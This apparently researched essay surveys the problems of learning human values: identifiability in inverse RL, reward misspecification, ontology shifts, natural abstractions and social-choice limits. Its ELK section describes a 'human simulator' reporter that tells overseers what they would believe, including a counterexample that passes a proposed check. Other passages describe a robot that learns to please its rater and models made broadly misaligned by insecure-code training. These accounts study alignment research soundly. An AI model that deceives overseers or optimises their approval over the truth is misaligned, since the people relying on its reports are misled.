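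His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she thinks vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 25% to 5%. The impact is −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2. If the sore arm is worth −0.5 to her, the vaccination is worth 1.5 overall. Conversely, given her beliefs and the disutility of the sore arm, a machine that observes her getting vaccinated can infer that flu is worth −2.5 or less to her. A machine that recorded only a high utility for being vaccinated might go on vaccinating her against diseases to which she was immune.

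The argument rests on worked examples rather than an experiment. It makes a good case that a few basic values, combined with knowledge of cause and effect, can determine a person's attitude to many things, including catastrophes that have never happened. It gives much less insight into what people would value for its own sake. For example, valuing health explains a person's attitude to the scorpion, but not why anyone wants Liverpool to score.

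The proposal also needs an observation model. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people act effectively to get what they want, given their beliefs, so the machine must know those beliefs. A man who takes anchovies from a shop shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the tin. The minus-sign problem also remains, because Miriam's values are equally coherent with every sign reversed. If flu were worth 10 to her and the sore arm 0.5, the formula would value the vaccination at −1.5, and she would still get vaccinated if she always chose the worse option. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because he believes it is harmless.

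### What more data can settle

More data can resolve some of the ambiguity if the data are varied enough. Suppose the owner takes a path to the park every morning and has breakfast at the café there. One reward function gives 10 for the breakfast and nothing for the walk. Another gives 10 for taking the path and nothing for the breakfast, and subtracts 10 if she leaves the park without eating. Both predict the same behaviour. If the council rerouted the path to a car park, so that only the road led to the park, the first would predict that she takes the road and the second that she keeps to the path.

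In general, adding γ × E[h(next situation)] − h(present situation) to the reward for every action does not change the behaviour that the reward predicts. Here h assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, E is the average over what may happen next, and γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. In the example, h is 10 in the park and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour in one environment cannot remove this ambiguity, however rich the data are.

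Two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently in what actions lead to. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on this result with a method that chooses which environment to watch the person in next. It learned equally useful rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed. Their guarantees assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. If β is wrong, or the person is slightly mistaken about the task, the bound on the machine's loss has one term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that stays constant. For a wrong β, the bound on the constant term grows with the square of the error, so a 50% error makes it 25 times as large as a 10% error does.

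That is fairly reassuring about small errors, but Villin and colleagues consider only people who behave exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with slightly different values would. Real people differ from the model in other ways, such as often being more impatient about the near future than about the distant future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever write a model free of such errors, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers a wider range of errors in the model and finds that very mild ones can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The calculation may not reveal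 the problem, because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only judgements of which answer is better can always find the language model people would most prefer, however many judgements it has. If one model writes slightly better recipes and another gives much safer medical advice, the judgements show which model answers each question better but not how much each difference matters.

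Pooling different people's judgements hides more. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie. The votes would also tie if the halves ranked the answers A, C, B and B, C, A, although everyone's second choice would then be C instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that identifying such a mixture requires rankings of at least three answers. In economics, *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) points out that for several models of imperfectly rational choice, even choices from every possible menu are consistent with more than one explanation.

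*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general limit on methods that use only records of a person's life. Suppose two worlds would produce the same records, but a different action is best for her in each. Any such method has the same chance of recommending a given action in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Longer records of the same kind do not change this. Reliable statements of preference, experiments or a justification for excluding one of the worlds could help.

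The same limit applies to a utility symbol, because only the designers' axioms connect it to the evidence. Suppose a robot has one symbol for the utility of its owner watching another episode and one for the utility of her going to bed. It starts by assigning equal probability to either being higher, and one of its axioms is that she makes the better choice nine times in ten. After she has watched another episode on ten nights running, the robot's odds that watching is better are about 3.5 billion to one. If bed is better and she stays up because she is weak-willed at midnight, each further night still raises the probability the robot assigns to watching being better.

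More cautious designers might allow a 10% chance that she makes the worse choice nine times in ten at that hour. The robot's probability that watching is better then rises to about 0.9 and stays there, even after a thousand nights, because "watching is better and she chooses well" and "bed is better and she chooses badly" predict the same behaviour. One morning she says that she should have gone to bed. If the robot takes this to be 19 times as likely when bed was better, the probability that bed is better rises from 0.1 to 0.68. The figure of 19 is another assumption about how her values affect her behaviour, and the robot will misread her remark if she says the same thing every morning out of habit.

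## Will the learned symbol mean what its designers meant?

A household robot can get plenty of honest feedback from its owner and still learn to estimate the wrong quantity, because many different quantities fit the same evidence. A utility symbol starts out as just a name, and its meaning comes to depend on the designers' axioms and on how the agent generalises from limited evidence.

### What the rater will say

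The simplest alternative to "how good this is" is "what the rater will say about it". Suppose the owner inspects each job the robot does and calls it good or bad. She has already judged the first four jobs in the table.

| Job | Is it good? | Will she call it good? |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner cooked through | Yes | Yes |
| Shirts scorched | No | No |
| Floor washed clean | Yes | Yes |
| Floor left sticky | No | No |
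| Boiler repaired, but leaking carbon monoxide | No | Yes |

The two columns agree on every job she has judged, so no test on similar jobs could reveal which one the robot has learned. They differ on the boiler because carbon monoxide has no smell. A robot that had learned the right-hand column would count the repair as a success.

The table assumes that the owner makes no mistakes in training. Real raters make some, and their mistakes are evidence that the symbol stands for the verdict rather than for quality. Suppose she has judged 100 jobs and wrongly approved five that were bad but looked tidy. If the symbol stands for quality, and her verdicts match quality 95% of the time with random mistakes, the probability of these verdicts is 0.95^95 × 0.05^5, or about 2.4 in a billion. If the symbol stands for her verdict, and the robot has worked out that she approves bad jobs that look tidy,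 the probability is 1. The evidence favours the second hypothesis by about 400 million to one.

A preference for simple hypotheses can outweigh this evidence for a while. If the rule about tidiness takes 50 extra bits to write down, a prior like AIXI's counts against the second hypothesis by about 10^15 to one. But the evidence for that hypothesis grows from about 29 bits after 100 jobs to about 286 bits after 1,000 jobs with 50 such mistakes, while the penalty stays at 50 bits. More data of the same kind therefore makes the robot more confident of the wrong meaning.

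If the designers knew in advance about the owner's weakness for tidiness, they could include it in the observation model. Both hypotheses would then predict the same verdicts, so the evidence would stop favouring the rival but would not count against it.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine the same problem in a system that answers questions. Their imaginary SmartVault guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for a series of actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these series are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the diamond may have been stolen even if the footage shows one on its pedestal.

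The predictor's internal calculations may still contain the truth. The designers therefore add a component called the reporter, which has access to those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

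- The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

People know the right answers to the training questions, so both reporters answer them identically. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If people got some of the training questions wrong, the simulator would score better than the translator because it would copy their mistakes.

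Designers could stage thefts that fool the camera, then supply the correct answers themselves. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who knows everything the designers know. That reporter would fail on thefts that also fool the designers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, later collected other people's proposals. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the predictor, since a human simulator can answer without using that state. The Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that a human viewer would consider possible. Its answers vary as required but are no better informed. This trick is easier to learn than honest translation when the human simulator is much simpler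 and faster than the translator, which seems most likely when the machine's model of the world is very unlike a person's. *ARC's first technical report* describes learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

People state their values in terms of people, friendships and promises. An agent might predict events better with an ontology, a set of objects and properties for describing the world, that contains none of these. If it switches to such an ontology, its utility function may not be well defined in the new terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. It gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are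 not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, does this with its reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. Let φ(t | s) be the probability that state s in the new ontology corresponds to state t in the old one. Then

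U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

where the sum runs over the old states. He chooses φ, along with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can stand in for the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

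De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four places. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of a search program matched each end with the same end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as most people would expect.

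The result is less clear for a different goal. If the designers had wanted the agent to stand in the third of the four places in the old corridor, the same map would give the five places utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would go to the fourth. That is right only if they meant "next to the right end" rather than "third from the left". Both descriptions fitted the same place in the old corridor, so the old utility function doesn't distinguish between them.

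De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also depends on the two models resembling each other, as the corridors do. A model built on friendships and one built on quantum fields have much less structure in common.

### Values about things in a person's model

John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of abstraction, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that the difficulty would remain even if people were ideal reasoners with a utility function. Their values would still concern latent variables, which they infer rather than observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Someone who wants strangers to be happy wants them to actually be happy, even if she never finds out whether they are. But "happiness" is a variable in her model of the world, and it may not correspond to anything outside that model.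 Wentworth's extreme case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist.

He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a remote country. She ranks a world low if its pictures include mass graves, but overlooks the genocide if they don't. The AI may conclude that she objects to news coverage of genocide rather than to genocide itself. If the AI asked her to rank its actions instead, she would have to predict their effects. Some of those actions might not fit her model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's.

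If the AI reasons with the human's model of the world, it will make wrong predictions wherever that model is wrong. But if it uses a better model, the variables she cares about may be undefined in it. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world or in another model, if any, her variables correspond to, and to say what "correspond" means.

Utility symbols also face this problem. Suppose the designers add the axiom that, other things being equal, an action that makes the owner's friends happier has higher utility. The agent must then connect "friend" and "happier" to the rest of its language. The designers could treat these words as further symbols with evidence attached, but each would also have rival interpretations. For example, "happier" might come to mean "looks happier to the owner".

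### Learning a person's concepts along with her values

An agent could try to infer a person's model and her values together. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tried this in a simple case, where the person's model is a rougher version of the machine's. Alice is walking through a city to get coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the whole map will conclude that she prefers fast food.

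Their alternative is to apply Bayes' rule to pairs, each consisting of a reward function R and a map T of the city as Alice understands it:

P(R, T | path) = P(path | R, T) × P(R, T) / P(path)

Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether she prefers the bakery or the restaurant, and gives an independent 0.3 chance that she doesn't know about the building. Once she walks to the restaurant, the probability that she prefers the bakery is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23, whereas the standard method would put it near zero. If she later chooses the bakery in a district where it is on an open street, the only explanation that fits both walks is that she prefers the bakery and did not know about the building.

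Rane and colleagues also derive a bound on how much worse a machine that learns from her could do by ignoring her map. The bound is proportional to the difference between the maps, to the largest reward, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is again the weight of a reward one step later. The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so small misunderstandings can matter a great deal when the task requires looking far ahead.

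They then ran simulations on three mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. One simulated walker preferred pink but did not realise she could walk through certain light blue squares, so she could reach pink in only one maze. The standard method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

A hundred people watched replays of the same paths and answered the same questions. In this hard case, 70% of them identified the walker's preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's, though four cases are very few for a correlation. The instructions had also told participants that some walkers might not notice the passages, and the researchers had built the same possibility into the joint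 method. So the experiment gives good evidence that an observer should consider what a person understands, but it does not show how a machine could discover which concepts are in doubt. Rane and colleagues accept that their hand-coded version would be insufficient in the real world, which has countless more features to consider.

### Concepts that come apart

Alice's concepts are simpler than the observer's, but they still fit the observer's model. Sometimes a better model splits a concept in a way people have never had to consider, which Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. For example, suppose a robot gets a reward for each red cube it sorts from a pile of red cubes and blue eggs. "Count the red objects" and "count the cubes" describe the same reward until somebody adds a red egg.

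In Armstrong's definition, a reward function splinters when the agent moves to a more detailed model and finds either no natural way to extend the reward or several that disagree. "Natural" means roughly that the extension has a simple definition in terms of the old reward and the two models. Without this condition, every reward function would splinter, because extensions such as "count all the red objects except this one" would also qualify. Armstrong does not specify how simple the definition must be.

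Friendship could splinter in the same way. In all the robot's evidence, the owner's friends enjoy her company, care what happens to her and are human. Then she starts spending her evenings talking to a chatbot. A robot that promotes her friendships should either encourage this or find her other company, depending on which of the three features make someone a friend. Its evidence does not settle which ones do.

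Armstrong calls the task of carrying a concept safely across such a change "concept extrapolation". He suggests that the agent should ask people for guidance when the natural extensions disagree, and act more cautiously the more they disagree. The agent has to compare the new situation with its original training cases, because if it has already settled on "count the red objects", it will not recognise a red egg as a difficult case.

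He also suggests that the agent should try to preserve whatever was constant in training. A machine that learns to tell happy people from sad people has seen only people, so it may learn a concept that also applies to smiling robots, and then replace people with robots. A rule to preserve background features would prevent this. But a strict version would also prevent nearly everything else, since even the date stayed within a narrow range during training. The designers would have to specify which features may change, which requires some knowledge of what the concept is for.

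Asking people for guidance works if they have an answer they have not yet given. They can easily say, for example, that smiling robots are not happy people. But the owner may have no settled view on whether a chatbot can be her friend, because her own concept has splintered along with the robot's. Armstrong thinks the agent then needs some way to resolve the ambiguity, and that more feedback of the same kind will not provide one.

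### What "tree" refers to

A more hopeful view is that most human concepts will survive the change to a better model. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others, and even an alien with a radically different model of the world could notice this. On this view, good learners in the same world converge on the same natural abstractions, the concepts that are most useful for prediction. A capable agent would then already have concepts close to "tree" and perhaps "friendship", and its designers would only have to indicate which ones they meant.

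The way children learn words gives this some support. A child learns "tree" from far too few examples to rule out every other possible grouping of objects, so she must already divide up the world roughly as adults do. People isolated for thousands of years would presumably still have a word for trees if trees grew where they lived.

The example led to a debate on an internet forum. A sceptic asked whether an acorn, a seedling or a log stripped of its bark is a tree, and expected answers to vary between cultures and one person's answers to vary with context. A defender of natural abstractions replied that a concept can be precise even if some cases are unclear. For example, a statistical cluster with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08 has an exact definition, although it may be uncertain whether a point at its edge belongs to it.

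The sceptic answered that this does not identify which pattern is intended. A machine that matches patterns to a few human examples needs a measure of simplicity and an assumption about how abstract human concepts are, and different choices will lead it to different patterns. The defender expected a large class of learners to converge eventually because they all learn from the same universe. A learner with separate concepts for saplings and logs would also predict less well, because it could not use what it learned about one to understand the other.

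Trees are a better example for the sceptic than the acorn. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)* (2021) explains that trees are scattered across the family tree of plants. Either the common ancestor of the maple and the mulberry was not a tree, or the common ancestor of the stinging nettle and the strawberry was a tree. Grouping plants by shape and grouping them by descent both reveal real patterns. Shape better predicts which plants give shade, while descent better predicts which have similar flowers. Cats are an easier case because ancestry, anatomy and behaviour all pick out the same animals.

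Even full convergence would not remove the first rival to human utility, because the owner's verdict on a job is as real a pattern as the quality of the job. An agent that predicts both her and the boiler well will have both concepts. Natural abstractions could still help a great deal by reducing an enormous number of candidates, including "all the red objects except this one", to a handful, but the designers would then have to find evidence that separates those. The theory is also at an early stage. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, criticises work on natural abstractions for having too few good examples and tying its mathematics to them too loosely.

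### Do neural networks share people's concepts?

Researchers have begun to compare language models' concepts with people's, but correct answers alone are not enough to show that they match. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A few exam questions can test a student's understanding because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, which the questions can reveal. A model could pass the same exam while misunderstanding the subject in a way no human would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. A model's sound answers about fairness are therefore weaker evidence that it has the human concept than the same answers from a person would be.

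*From Tokens to Thoughts* compares the internal representations of more than 40 language models with classic data on human categories, including Rosch's. The models broadly agree with people about the boundaries between categories, but their representations are more compressed than people's and miss some finer distinctions.

*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) is more encouraging for natural abstractions. Imel and Zaslavsky gave language models random systems of categories and had them restructure these repeatedly. The systems moved towards the efficiency of human category systems, conveying more meaning for a given complexity. Only Gemini 2.0, the model best at learning from examples in its prompt, reproduced the wide range of efficient systems found among people, while the others settled on overly simple ones. Gemini 2.0 is several generations old, so current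 models may well do better.

The results for abstract concepts are less favourable. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the kinds of features, such as social or sensory ones, that people and models use to give these concepts meaning. The models' patterns correlate substantially more with one another than with people's. The models have converged, as the hopeful view predicts, but on something other than the human concepts. Because they learn from much the same text, their agreement may be due more to that text than to the concepts being natural.

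Moral concepts matter most for learning human utility. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, examined 23 models and found that their internal representations often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to distinguish typical from marginal examples within a category. Training the models to give the right answers had left this structure unchanged. Changing the structure directly made the models harder to mislead with adversarial prompts. This suggests that designers should check a model's representation of a value as well as its answers, and that they can reduce the problems they find.

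Finally, some experiments test how models generalise. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measures the effect across many models by comparing versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Some models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, but a group of seven, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, did not. The insecure code was consistent with both a narrow lesson about programming and a broad one about how to behave, and different models learned different lessons from it. Testing them on more code would not have shown which lesson each had learned.

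## Is there a single human utility for the agent to learn?

Even with sound evidence and the right concepts, a value learner can accurately estimate the human utility of an outcome only if the outcome has one. But one person's values may not fit on a single scale, and different people's values may not combine into one scale.

### Gaps in one person's preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects the assumption that a person chooses roughly as if she were maximising a utility function. Part of its case is that biases make her choices hard to interpret. Many of these biases may be a sensible use of limited time and attention, and a machine could allow for that and still look for an underlying utility function. The deeper objection is that some choices may have no utility function behind them.

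Suppose someone can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither is better and yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, the offer of a slightly larger flat abroad would persuade her to move. If she still can't choose, no utility function fits her preferences, because staying would need the same utility as moving to either flat, even though she prefers the larger one. Her preferences violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in real people's preferences.

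The usual defence of completeness is that gaps in a person's preferences expose her to exploitation. If she has the larger flat abroad, she may agree to give it up and stay at home, since she prefers neither. She may then agree to give up staying at home for the smaller flat, ending up worse off than she began. But she can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, which requires her to remember past offers but not to rank freedom against security.

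Even a complete ranking would leave out her reasons. On this account, people construct their preferences from values such as honesty, health and beauty. They judge the options by each value, weigh these judgements against one another where they can, and then decide. A utility function captures at most the result of the weighing. That may be enough for buying groceries, where people trade quality against price fairly easily, but her grocery choices reveal little about how she would weigh freedom against security. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that utility functions struggle to distinguish enduring values from fleeting preferences, and proposes more structured "thick models of value". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while interacting with an AI system, so the preferences may change as the system learns them.

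Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore replace the goal of maximising a person's utility, except in narrow tasks. They want each AI system to follow standards suited to its role, negotiated among the people it affects. A general assistant would aim to do what a good assistant does. It would help the woman understand her choice about emigrating without deciding which option is best or steering her towards it. This avoids inventing an exchange rate between freedom and security. But "good assistant" is also an informal concept. They expect designers to teach it largely through human judgements, so the problems of learning from such judgements remain.

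### What alignment papers mean by values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how often researchers make these assumptions. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback or preferences, then kept 94 that treat values as a central concern. Two people annotated each paper.

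| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Bases values on principles | 9% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% |
| Does not identify whose values it means | 91% |
| Treats values as static | 53% |

The sample makes some of these results likely. The starting papers popularised methods that learn a reward from preferences and maximise it, so papers that cite them will often use these methods. Using such a method doesn't commit a researcher to the view that people have utility functions. The high figure for papers that leave "values" undefined is more informative, because a researcher can use the method and still explain what she means by the word.

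Some of the annotations are also unreliable. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement between annotators of around 85%, but the rates they list for 15 questions average only 70%. Annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relies on preferences or principles, 75% on whether it defines values, and 51%, little better than chance, on whether it treats values as static.

### Combining several people's preferences

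Suppose that each person does have a complete ranking. A household robot serves three people and has time for one job.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Cooking | Gardening | Cleaning |
| Sister | Gardening | Cleaning | Cooking |
| Lodger | Cleaning | Cooking | Gardening |

Two of the three people prefer cooking to gardening, two prefer gardening to cleaning, and two prefer cleaning to cooking. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, so whichever job the robot picks, two people would prefer the same alternative.

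The robot could instead give each job two points for a first place and one for a second. Every job then gets three points. Now suppose the sister moves cooking above cleaning, keeping gardening first. Cooking rises to four points and gardening stays at three, so the robot ranks cooking above gardening, although nobody has changed their mind about those two jobs.

This points system is called the Borda count, and developers use something like it without choosing to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports a proof that training a language model on comparisons pooled from many people amounts to a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if an unrepresentative group of contractors supplies the comparisons, the model optimises an implicit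 rule for combining their views, not society's preferences.

A different rule would not help if it treats all people alike and all jobs alike, and ranks any two jobs only by how people rank those two. Such a rule must treat all three of the two-to-one splits in the table the same way. If the majority wins each time, the result is a circle, and if the minority wins, the circle runs the other way. Otherwise, every such split must be a tie. But if the owner and her sister both rank the jobs cooking, gardening, cleaning, while the lodger keeps his ranking, cleaning ties with both cooking and gardening. Cooking and gardening must then tie too, although all three people prefer cooking to gardening.

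Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. Suppose a rule for ranking three or more options always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair using only people's rankings of that pair. The rule then follows one person's preferences, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A theorem of John Harsanyi's covers agents that can use utilities. It assumes that every person and the agent satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that they share the same beliefs, and that the agent prefers whatever everyone prefers. The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

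U(x) = w₁ × U₁(x) + w₂ × U₂(x) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(x)

Maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities preserves the goal of maximising expected utility but leaves the weights open. Suppose the utilities of cooking, gardening and cleaning are 1, 0.9 and 0 for the owner, 0, 1 and 0.2 for her sister, and 0.5, 0 and 1 for the lodger. With equal weights, gardening has the highest total at 1.9, against 1.5 for cooking and 1.2 for cleaning. If the lodger's weight doubles, cleaning has the highest total at 2.2. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who did not know which of these people she would turn out to be should give each the same probability. But equal weights mean little unless the three people's utilities are on a common scale, and their preferences do not determine one.

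### Conflicts that remain when everyone's wellbeing is known

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems, which might be able to compare people's preferences. He worries more about theorems in population ethics, which cause trouble even for an agent that knows exactly how well off everyone is. The simplest one he gives comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It can be illustrated with four populations:

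- P is a population of people with excellent lives, all at a welfare level of 100.
- Q contains the same people at level 101, plus a huge number of others whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. Improving some lives and adding others worth living does not make things worse, so Q is at least as good as P.
- R has as many people as Q, all at level 2. If the added group is large enough, R's equality makes it at least as good as Q.
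- S has as many people as R, all at level 3. Everyone is better off than in R, so S is better than R.

It follows that S is better than P. But it also seems plausible that some population with excellent lives, which we can take to be P, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large, and S is such a population. Each of the four judgements has some appeal, but no utility function can satisfy them all, because it would have to assign S a higher value than P and also a value no higher than P's.

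Learning from people does not solve this. If they endorse each judgement when asked about it separately, any utility function the agent fits to their answers must contradict one of those answers. Eckersley proposes that the agent represent the conflict as uncertainty instead. It could use a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. He proves that at least two of the four comparisons must stay open. If the agent is unsure only about P and S, for example, the other three comparisons still imply that S is better.

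The agent could also assign probabilities to complete orderings. Every complete ordering violates at least one of the four judgements, so the agent's probabilities for the four add up to at most 3, and its average confidence in them is at most 75%.

The agent still has to act, and Eckersley considers doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but finds none ideal. If the agent used its probabilities to calculate an average utility and maximised that, the conflict would return, because the average is a utility function and must overrule one of the judgements. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. His proposal replaces the goal of maximising expected human utility but does not say exactly what an agent should do instead.

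### Ignorance and fuzziness

Averaging makes sense when an agent merely lacks information. The sandwich drone's owner is in some particular place, and finding out where would settle which utility function to use. Whether a chatbot can be her friend may be a different kind of question, because someone could know every fact about her, the chatbot and how people use the word "friend", and still find the question open.

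People may never have had an exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable worlds for an agent to discover. In a forum discussion, one researcher called this "fuzziness" and doubted that probability theory describes it well. A system that separates the two kinds of world draws its own boundary, much as a neural network does between cats and dogs.

An agent that averages over readings of a human value can achieve less than one that knows which reading is right. For example, a robot might have 100 hours to spend on its owner's friendships. On one reading of "friendship", only the hours it spends arranging visits count, and on the other, only the hours it spends improving the chatbot. The value on each reading is the square root of the hours that count, and the robot gives each reading a weight of 0.5. It maximises expected value by spending 50 hours on each activity, which is worth √50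 ≈ 7.1 on either reading. If it knew which reading was right, it could spend all 100 hours on the activity that counts and achieve a value of 10.

An ignorant robot should therefore be willing to give up to 2.9 units of utility to learn the answer. If the concept is fuzzy, there is no answer to find, and the robot keeps dividing its time. The gap grows if value is proportional to the hours that count, because every division then scores 50 on average, compared with 100 for a robot with a settled reading.

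A critic in the discussion feared astronomical waste if an agent spent the universe's resources on values that people might have but don't. He also worried that the agent would hinder people from making up their minds, because they might then want to change its utility function. The researcher replied that a known loss may be acceptable if the alternative is maximising the wrong thing, especially if extra resources add less and less value.

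The objection about waste holds only if one reading is right or people will eventually adopt one. If the concept stays open, no reading is correct, and dividing the robot's time is a reasonable compromise. The worry about obstruction is harder to answer. A robot with permanently fixed weights would have no reason to accept its owner's later decision unless its designers had made that decision count as evidence about utility.

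### Learning about one's own values

People often talk as if they could be mistaken about their values, as when they say they thought they wanted something, then tried it and found they did not. John Wentworth and David Lorell take this talk seriously. They hold that people have beliefs about their own values, and that feelings such as pleasure and disgust are evidence for those beliefs.

Their example is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Someone enjoys it and concludes that it is good, then feels disgusted when he learns what it is. On reflection, he realises that he has an inborn aversion to putting insects in his mouth, which would make him feel disgust whatever his values were, so he gives the disgust less weight.

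This is ordinary reasoning about causes. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.2 that eating larvae goes against his values, and an independent probability of 0.5 that he has the aversion. Either would certainly cause disgust, and nothing else would. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so feeling disgust raises the probability that eating larvae goes against his values to 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33. If he then becomes certain that he has the aversion, that probability falls back to 0.2.

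If this is right, a value learner could join an inquiry that people are already conducting and still aim to maximise expected human utility. But nothing guarantees that the inquiry will converge. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had values to discover. They compare this to a reasoner that is certain it lives in a simple computer simulation but actually receives pictures from a webcam. It would keep learning about simulated objects that don't exist.

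One critic objected that someone who gives up a teenage creed has usually changed his values rather than discovered what they already were. Another pointed out that two people could have the same feelings and still disagree about whether to enter the experience machine, and that no evidence could show which of them had misread his values.

Wentworth replied that a quantity can be meaningful even if all the evidence leaves it slightly uncertain. In a simple model of a gas, for example, knowing the speed of every particle still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature. The example shows that uncertainty this small is harmless, but the two people have a much larger disagreement, about how to spend the rest of their lives.

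### When refining one's values pays

A person may gain from examining her values even if they never become final. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a theorem about this using Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, in which a person can always divide an action into more specific ones.

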